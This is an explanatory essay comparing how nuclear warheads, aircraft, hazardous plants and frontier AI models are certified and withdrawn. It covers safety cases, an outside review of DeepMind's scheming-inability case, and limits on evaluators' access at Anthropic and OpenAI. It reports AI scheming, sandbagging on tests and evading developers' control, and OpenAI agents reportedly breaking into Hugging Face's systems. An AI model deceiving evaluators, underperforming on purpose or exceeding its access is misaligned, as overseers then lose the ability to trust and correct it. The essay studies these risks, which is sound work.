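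Suppose inspectors find a small gap in an old warhead where an adhesive has shrunk. Some engineers measure the gap, others calculate how it would disturb the implosion, and others look for past nuclear tests of devices with similar gaps. The rival laboratory does its own calculation. If both laboratories find that the margin is still several times the uncertainty, the decision is easy. If they disagree, no formula can decide between them, so the director has to judge which analysis deserves more trust. Miller accepts that the outcome is not a proof and that it depends on the credibility of the experts and the integrity of the process.

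Miller also points out that there is only one set of data, however many assessments there are. This stops either laboratory from winning an argument with evidence that the other cannot see, but it also limits how much protection extra reviews can give. Suppose each of three reviewers independently overlooks 10% of the flaws that the data could reveal, and another 1% of all flaws leave no trace in the data. Together the reviewers would miss about 1.1% of all flaws, and a fourth reviewer would reduce this only to about 1.0%. The reviewers may also overlook the same flaws, just as Knight and Leveson found that programmers at two universities made the same mistakes.

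### Schneider's charge and Miller's warning

Miller quotes Schneider as calling certification a "quasi-political exercise" and writing that "vested interests have developed at the labs". Miller replies from experience that every step of the process was extremely intense and that reviewers examined all the assumptions and uncertainties.

Schneider's charge is about incentives, which this does not address, though it would be a good answer to a charge of carelessness. Both design laboratories receive money for stewardship, and neither has an obvious reason to conclude that stewardship has failed. Each may be eager to find a mistake in a particular warhead designed by the other, but both still have an interest in the programme as a whole. Miller was a director of Livermore, which does not make the account wrong but does make it an insider's.

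Strategic Command is a better answer to Schneider, because its commander would have to rely on the weapons and does not run a laboratory. But the commander's panel still works from the same data. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often the rival teams and red teams have disagreed with a design team, and what the director then did. The laboratories could probably publish this record without revealing how any weapon works. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews change decisions.

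Miller worries more about overconfidence than about politics, and asks whether the people who judge the stockpile understand what they know and what they don't. More internal review may not help, since people who trained together can share a blind spot. Miller wants an external review that would cover this problem, the fragile factories, and the loss of the skills needed for major design changes. But few outsiders know enough to do it. The last such panel, in 1999, included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore.

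### How a safety case works

Much of the reasoning in the yearly assessment takes place in meetings and in experts' minds. A safety case puts such reasoning in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, companies in dangerous industries had mostly shown that they followed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the company itself has to argue that the system is safe, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

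A safety case begins with a claim, which should specify the system, the setting and how much risk is acceptable. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence such as test results supports the smallest. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. All the doubt then lies in the smaller claims and the evidence, where reviewers can look for it.

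Reviewers record their objections as defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might be wrong. The company must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also keep refuted defeaters on file so later reviewers can see which doubts others have already considered.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the useful conclusion drawn from it. "The model failed all 60 attempts" is a measurement, while "users will not get this help from the model" is a useful conclusion. Moving from the first to the second requires a theory, an accepted explanation of why such results support such conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI evaluators mostly lack such theories.

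### An example: a model without a dangerous ability

A developer might claim that, for the next year, its new model will not give untrained users enough help to make a certain toxin. The table shows a simplified safety case for that claim.

| Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained person needs expert help with one difficult stage | Interviews with chemists | There is an easier method that the chemists did not consider |
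| The model cannot give this help in tests | It fails all 60 attempts at similar tasks | The graders overlooked answers that were partly useful |
| It would do no better for a determined user | Skilled testers tried many prompts and tools | Users find a better technique, or the model recognised the tests and held back |
| It will not improve too much during the year | A forecast of gains from new tools | A new tool helps more than expected |

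The developer's main claim could be false even if the first two claims are true. The third claim is the first to extend the test results to actual use, and the fourth extends them over time.

Even if the tests are perfectly realistic, 60 failed attempts show only that the success rate is below about 5%, by the 3/n rule. At a rate of 5%, twenty determined users with one try each would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Doubts about the separate claims also add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the four claims can, in the worst case, be only 80% sure that all four are true, because the four 5% doubts add up to 20%.

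Bloomfield and Rushby would also ask how much more likely the test result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks an ability, and that a model without it would fail all the tests 99% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail them all only 5% of the time, then seeing the model fail them all raises the assessor's confidence that it lacks the ability from 50% to 95%. If that 5% were instead 30%, because a capable model might hold back or the testers might use it badly, confidence would rise only to 77%.

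Buhl and colleagues sketch a larger case of this type, only as an illustration. They define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They allow for a year of improvements to prompts and tools, plus some further training, and require a new case once the model improves by more than that. No feasible number of tests could directly support a figure of one in ten million, so nearly all the support would have to come from experts' account of how such an event could happen and what could prevent it.

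### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

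Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each first read the case alone to avoid influencing the others. They then worked together to study its scope, identify ways the model could cause harm, look for defeaters at every step and weigh the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases to argue that parts of the original case do not justify deployment.

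The reviewers worked mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the two groups had little other contact. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

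The reviewers' most important finding is that they saw no hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could do harm. Engineers normally use one to decide what the system must never do and how rare each failure must be. DeepMind may have done this work but did not publish it. Its safety framework considers misuse, misalignment and the use of AI in AI research separately, so it could miss cases where a person and a misaligned model cause harm together. They add that a model could do severe harm through ordinary unreliability, without any scheming.

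Experience in aviation suggests this is a serious gap. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a system failing to meet its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were inadequate, usually because engineers had overlooked or misjudged a hazard. They cite the two crashes of the redesigned Boeing 737, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a developer can test a model very carefully for stealth and still miss a danger that doesn't depend on stealth.

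Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents to show that severe harm does not require great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, and neither company was looking for sabotage. But if ordinary checks can miss an accidental fault of this size, they might also miss a deliberate one, and DeepMind offered little evidence that they would not.

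The reviewers also asked how long the case would stay valid. DeepMind's documents assume that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next scheduled tests will stay below the dangerous level. Like any safety buffer, this depends on a forecast of progress. The reviewers are concerned because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities that its case requires models to lack. The reviewers want a safety case to state and justify how long it is valid, and to describe the behaviour that would make it invalid.

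The reviewers found moderate support in the test results for the claim that Gemini does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the tested abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. The reviewers declined to publish numerical ratings of the evidence's strength because the tests overlap and the numbers would be highly subjective.

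Bloomfield helped invent the method the reviewers used, and some of their complaints are about departures from its rules. They also judged the safety case by the standard of a deployment decision, though it may have been a research paper. They acknowledge that the case was unusually clear and that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. But the complaints about undefined terms and missing hazards do not depend on any particular method, and a decision-maker would need answers to them.

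### Critics and supporters of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the substance. An AI safety case is mostly an argument, made once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing too dangerous. Aircraft makers test engines too, for example by firing birds into them, but their argument that an engine is safe also rests on decisions made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made.

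They propose starting with the hazards and recording what the developer did about each one during training, at release and afterwards. To keep a model from helping with biological weapons, for example, a developer might limit what it learns about the subject, train it to refuse and add filters. Some risk will remain, and a named person has to accept it. They cite a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Somebody would still have to justify accepting the scheming that remained.

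This would produce more varied evidence than tests of the finished model alone. For example, a developer that had removed dangerous material from the training data would have a reason to expect the model to lack that information, as well as a test result suggesting that it does. But Feakins and colleagues have only outlined their argument and have not applied it to a real model. Evaluators would still need to know how well each measure works in untested conditions.

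Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic about the evidence. They write that tests which treat the model as a black box give very low confidence, and that improving these tests will not make that confidence high. They see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in any safety case, because people who want to release a product tend to notice the evidence in its favour.

One recommendation is to add a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Engineers can then concentrate on proving that the guard works. This approach suits an AI model that controls a machine with known safe limits. It suits a general chatbot less well, because a guard that recognises every dangerous answer may be nearly as hard to certify as the chatbot.

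Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer arguments from a system's design to arguments from probability. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb, because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This argument is stronger than any calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. AI developers who claim that a model is incapable of something would like to make this kind of argument, but they infer the incapacity from tests rather than from the model's design.

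Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

Buhl and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the main argument for safety cases. When a developer has to write down every step of its safety argument, both the developer and outsiders are more likely to notice a weak one. If a safeguard later fails, everyone can see which conclusions depended on it. Regulators can also demand a safe result without prescribing methods that may soon be out of date. Buhl and colleagues admit that reviewing a case is slow and subjective, that a poor one may pass, and that there is little direct evidence that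 safety cases prevent accidents.

The DeepMind review is a small piece of evidence for their view. Six part-time reviewers with hardly any inside information found several serious gaps, mainly because DeepMind had published its argument. A collection of test scores would have given them much less to dispute. But while a clear argument can expose weak evidence, somebody still has to obtain better evidence and show it to the reviewers.

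### What developers let reviewers see

A director at Los Alamos cannot keep warhead data from the reviewers at Livermore, but AI evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic from August to October 2026, when its staff worked there to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It estimated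 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any private information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. METR concedes, in a German translation of the assessment (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

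Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The danger is real, and the weapons laboratories keep their data secret for a similar reason. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish says, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains each redaction.

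METR's access was still valuable. In its public report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, which METR could read, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Someone with only the public report could not have known that the figure was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

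METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic more directly in May, when it found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey about the use of the model that provided little evidence about risk. Needing a developer's permission has therefore not stopped METR from disagreeing in public, but it could still make an evaluator more cautious, since the developer decides whether to invite it back.

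OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce, another evaluator, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation in a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

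The fourth assessor is Apollo Research, which studies scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether models do this in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo had already argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says this kind of problem arises well before a model is finished.

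UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement lets Apollo examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

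Mowshowitz also quotes a rule about what employees tell the evaluators. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company keep some true and important facts out of the report.

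| Reviewers | What they can examine | Who sets the limits | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival weapons laboratory | The shared data on the warhead | The government | Little more than the conclusion |
| Barrett and colleagues, on DeepMind | Published documents | DeepMind | The whole review |
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic | Conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
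| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Agreed records, models and staff | OpenAI and Apollo, by agreement | Two planned reports, possibly with redactions |

The weapons reviewers have the best access but belong to the same small profession as the people they review. The AI evaluators are separate organisations and can criticise a developer in public, which a weapons designer whose doubts are classified cannot do. But the evaluators have no independent right to the evidence.

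Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out serious deception by it. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and do not consider the top two feasible yet. To protect auditors' independence, they want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Several of the coauthors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, but the proposals would also restrict those organisations.

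Reviewers also need someone who can act on their doubts. If the commander of Strategic Command loses confidence in a warhead, that assessment goes to the President, who can order a nuclear test. When METR told Anthropic that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, it was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do.

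## Standards of evidence and conditions for withdrawal

Whether a doubt about a system is serious enough to act on depends on what its makers were required to show and whether anyone decided in advance what would end the approval. Governments and companies have settled these matters very differently for warheads, aircraft, industrial plants and AI models.

### What makers have to show

| System | What somebody must show | To whom | Who bears the burden of proof |
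|---|---|---|---|
| US warheads | High confidence that each type is safe and reliable | The President | The weapons laboratories and Strategic Command |
| Aircraft systems | At most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from each cause, and none from a single fault | The aviation authority | The manufacturer |
| Aircraft software | A development process strict enough for the worst effect of an error | The aviation authority | The manufacturer |
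| Hazardous plants in Britain | Risk "as low as reasonably practicable" | The safety regulator and, after a prosecution, a court | The operator |
| AI models, under developers' own policies | Abilities below a danger threshold, or adequate safeguards | The developer's leaders | The developer, which also judges the result |
| The most capable AI models, under EU law | That the developer has assessed and reduced severe risks | The European Commission | The developer, though the Commission must justify a restriction |

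The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) describes the standard for warheads as "a high level of confidence" and gives no probability. This wording is more honest than a precise figure would be, because the evidence supports so few calculations. But two experts can agree on all the evidence about a warhead and still disagree about whether confidence in it is high, and neither can show that the other has misapplied the standard.

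### Where one in a billion came from

In the 1960s British regulators asked the makers of automatic landing systems to show that these would cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Regulators later set numerical targets for all the systems on an airliner. The European authority's guidance, known as AMC 25.1309, explains the reasoning:

- Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
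- Faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per ten million hours, and new aircraft should do no worse.
- Nobody could check that total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. Regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The target therefore began as a description of how safe airliners already were, and the guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all just within the limit, would have three times the intended risk. Even 100 conditions at their limits would cause about ten catastrophes in 30 years in Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft. The fleet can do better only if most of the conditions stay well below the limit.

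Manufacturers must also show that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. Engineers can check this from the design, without estimating a tiny probability. Less serious failures have looser limits of roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" failure and 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" one, which might add to the crew's workload. If engineers underrate how serious a failure would be, they will require too little protection against it.

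Under the standard DO-178C, software developers must meet a list of objectives rather than a failure rate, because regulators accept that nobody can calculate a failure rate for software. The list depends on the worst effect an error could have. It has 71 objectives for software that could cause a catastrophe and none for software that cannot affect safety.

For the most critical software, one objective covers decisions that combine several yes-or-no conditions. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the engine is idling, testers must show that changing either condition by itself changes the outcome. A decision with ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination. Such objectives make careless work much less likely, but nobody has shown how to derive a failure rate from meeting 71 of them. The main evidence for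 the approach is the good record of the aircraft that have used it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law mostly requires the operator of a dangerous plant to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", rather than to meet a fixed target. In a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

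Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people, and a new valve would remove this risk for 20 years. On average, the valve would save 0.02 lives. If the operator values each life at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. If the valve costs £60,000, its cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the operator has to install it. If the valve costs £4 million, the operator could probably refuse.

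Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. It seldom asks for more precautions once the yearly risk is below 1 in a million. In a prosecution, the operator must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

This standard suits systems that nobody can test fully, because engineers can often tell that a precaution helps without knowing the total risk. Deciding when to stop adding precautions is harder, because that depends on the size of the risk. If the true chance of the accident were 1 in 1,000, the same valve would be worth £400,000, and an operator who had refused to pay that much would have been wrong.

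### Safeguard F

A withdrawal condition is a finding or event, stated in advance, that ends a certificate or an agreement that depends on the certificate. When an aircraft loses its approval, airlines stop flying it. The main American condition for warheads instead allows the country to leave a treaty so that it can test a weapon in which experts have lost confidence.

Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, declared that the United States would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small. He was optimistic about stockpile stewardship but acknowledged that it might fall short, so he attached conditions. The White House listed six in 1997, when Clinton sent the finished Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate. Five concern stewardship, the laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and the monitoring of other countries,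 and the sixth, Safeguard F, is the condition for withdrawal.

Suppose new experiments raise doubts about the primary of a submarine missile warhead. Under Safeguard F and the treaty, events would follow this order:

1. The laboratory directors, the commander of Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council (a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments) advise the secretaries of the two departments.
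2. The secretaries consider whether this type of warhead is critical to nuclear deterrence. If it is, and a high level of confidence in its safety or reliability can no longer be certified, they inform the President.
3. The President consults Congress and decides whether to use the treaty's "supreme national interests" clause.
4. The government gives six months' notice to the other members, the treaty's Executive Council, its depositary and the UN Security Council. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the notice must describe the extraordinary events behind the decision.
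5. The United States carries out whatever tests it needs.

The preparations would take much longer than the notice period. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) puts the time needed to resume testing at 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision. Even the 36-month goal assumes limited instruments and a way around legal obstacles. The military could therefore spend two or three years either relying on a warhead that its own experts doubted or doing without it.

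A small demonstration test for political reasons might take only 6 to 10 months, according to a 2011 Energy Department report cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*. The paper also cites a 2003 Sandia estimate that one underground test would cost about $132 million to $146 million in today's money. That is about a third of the National Ignition Facility's annual cost, so Schneider's comparison is fairer for a single test than for a regular programme. A test meant to explain a fault would probably cost more because it would need better instruments.

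Safeguard F sensibly requires no proof that a warhead is faulty; it is enough that the experts can no longer vouch for it. But every step leaves room for discretion. The secretaries may decide that the warhead is not critical, and Clinton promised only to "be prepared" to withdraw, so an adviser who has lost confidence in a weapon cannot force a test.

### Why Safeguard F does not bind a president

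The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* traces such safeguards to 1963, when the military chiefs set four conditions for supporting a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy's assurances that the government would meet them helped persuade the Senate to approve that treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Supporters of the wider ban tried the same approach in 1999. Senator Joseph Biden explained that Clinton's safeguards were only statements of policy, which could not bind later presidents, whereas conditions in the Senate's resolution of ratification could. The Senate agreed to add the safeguards to the resolution as conditions, but then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, so the conditions never took effect.

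Congress wrote the annual assessment of warheads into law a few years later. The law requires experts to examine the evidence every year, but how a president responds to an unfavorable assessment still depends on a promise made by an earlier president.

The United States has signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 specified countries ratify it. As of December 2025, eight of them had never done so, and Russia had revoked its ratification. As a signatory, the United States still has a duty under international law to uphold the treaty, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns against testing, argues that a nuclear explosion would violate this duty.

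The domestic ban has its own withdrawal condition. Under the 1992 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, the United States may not test underground after 30 September 1996 unless another country does so first. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, which lifted the ban. No president has ordered a test since, and the moratorium has continued as a policy. A foreign explosion is much easier to observe than a loss of confidence among experts, but it is not evidence of whether American warheads work.

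### The order of October 2025

The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) quotes President Trump's announcement of 29 October 2025 that he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" and that the process would begin immediately. Two former government officials, Goodman and Mallin, point out in the *Foreign Service Journal* that the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear tests. They add that the latest certification of the stockpile was completed on 22 September, five weeks before the order.

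Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead Strategic Command, told senators the day after the announcement that he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal. So none of the events that Safeguard F describes had happened. Trump cited other countries' testing programmes as his reason.

Officials have since interpreted the order in different ways. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "noncritical explosions" involving the other parts of a weapon. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and did not rule out full underground explosions. He accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, said the Chinese yields were in the hundreds of tons, and called the American position an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries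 deny the accusation, and some experts have challenged it.

Two days later Correll endorsed the latest certification. Correll was in command by then, according to Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. Military Times reports that Correll promised to keep monitoring the matter closely.

In May, Wright distinguished the technical case for nuclear testing from the political one. *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report on US Senate testimony by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes him as saying that the laboratories and Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile, but that the President might have "other reasons" to want a test. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, agreed that the question was partly geopolitical and political. TASS also reports that Williams opposes resuming tests and is ready to tell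 the White House that.

On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off a large explosion under the Nevada desert using only chemical explosives (NNSA, 2026). The experiment should help the agency detect "decoupled" tests, in which a country muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large underground chamber. The United States believes that China did this in June 2020.

In October the US government still had not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would resume, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi. The following month Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

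A certificate cannot settle an argument like DiNanno's, because rivals might learn something useful from secret explosions even if every American warhead works. The strongest reply is that the United States has the least to gain from a return to testing, because it has run more tests and has better simulations than either rival. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that renewed American tests would let Russia and China catch up. Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA before Williams, says that very small tests would provide some extra information but that it isn't needed for stewardship.

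### Requiring a technical need

Some critics of the order want Congress to ensure that a test has a technical purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would require the head of NNSA to certify, before each test, that its objectives could not be achieved by simulation and are important enough to end the moratorium. Part of the certification would be public. The weakness is that a determined president could replace the head of NNSA, who is a presidential appointee.

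*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Horsford, 2026), by Steven Horsford, a member of Congress from Nevada, would allow a nuclear explosion only after a new foreign test or a finding of technical need. For such a finding, the three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command, who are responsible for the annual assessments, would all have to agree that a test is necessary to resolve a problem with a weapon. The President would also have to notify Congress 180 days ahead, and Congress would have to approve.

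Requiring unanimity reduces the risk of testing unnecessarily but increases the risk of missing a genuine need. If each of the four officials had a 90% chance of recognising such a need, and they judged independently, all four would recognise it only 66% of the time. The amendment also requires the votes of two-thirds of all senators, so 34 could block a test that all four officials considered essential.

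Horsford had introduced a similar bill in November 2025. A summary on congress.wiki (2025) lists delay and the politicisation of technical decisions among the bill's possible drawbacks. The delay seems minor, since 180 days is far shorter than the time needed to prepare a test with good instruments. Politicisation is a more serious objection, because the four officials would know that their finding could allow a test the President wanted for other reasons.

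The idea has made little progress. Salem (2026) reports in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi’s and others* that in June a member of the House Armed Services Committee withdrew another amendment on nuclear testing. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* that the Senate committee took up no such amendments, although some Republican offices had considered making the country readier for very small explosions. Horsford submitted the amendment for the full House's debate on the defence bill, but there is no report that the House adopted it.

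### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft whether or not its maker agrees. The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for what to do if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down, but it did not ground the aircraft.

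In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. Officials thought the instructions would control the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash, citing wreckage and satellite data that linked the two accidents.

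The delay is hard to defend because the FAA's own estimate was so high. Like Boeing's original safety analysis, the delay relied on pilots to recognise the problem quickly. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", the rule against single faults would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

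The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change the software so that it compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never overpowers the pilot. The company also had to separate some wiring, and airlines had to train pilots in simulators and check each aircraft. European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves and approved it two months later.

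Regulators relied on an explanation of the crashes and on tests showing that the new design removed the cause, and did not ask for a long failure-free record. By the 3/n rule, showing a fatal accident rate below one per million flights with 95% confidence would have required Boeing to complete 3 million flights without a fatal accident, which is impossible while the aircraft is grounded. Relying on an explanation and tests is reasonable when investigators understand a failure well, but it offers little protection against a different fault.

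Authorities can act faster when the fault is visible. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Airlines inspected the panels and their bolts, and began flying the aircraft again within three weeks.

### The suspension of Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

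California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days later. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers the company hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video, and that staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash.

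The department got the full video on 13 October and acted 11 days later. Half the delay therefore arose because the company held the evidence that could end its own permit. A rule that also punishes misleading the regulator is a good response, since it gives a company a reason to report bad news promptly.

The department set no fixed period or number of miles for Cruise's return; the company had to convince officials that it had met their requirements. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars and resumed some driving with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the driverless permits. An open-ended standard lets a regulator respond to what it learns, but a company cannot tell how much evidence would be enough.

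### When AI developers say they would stop

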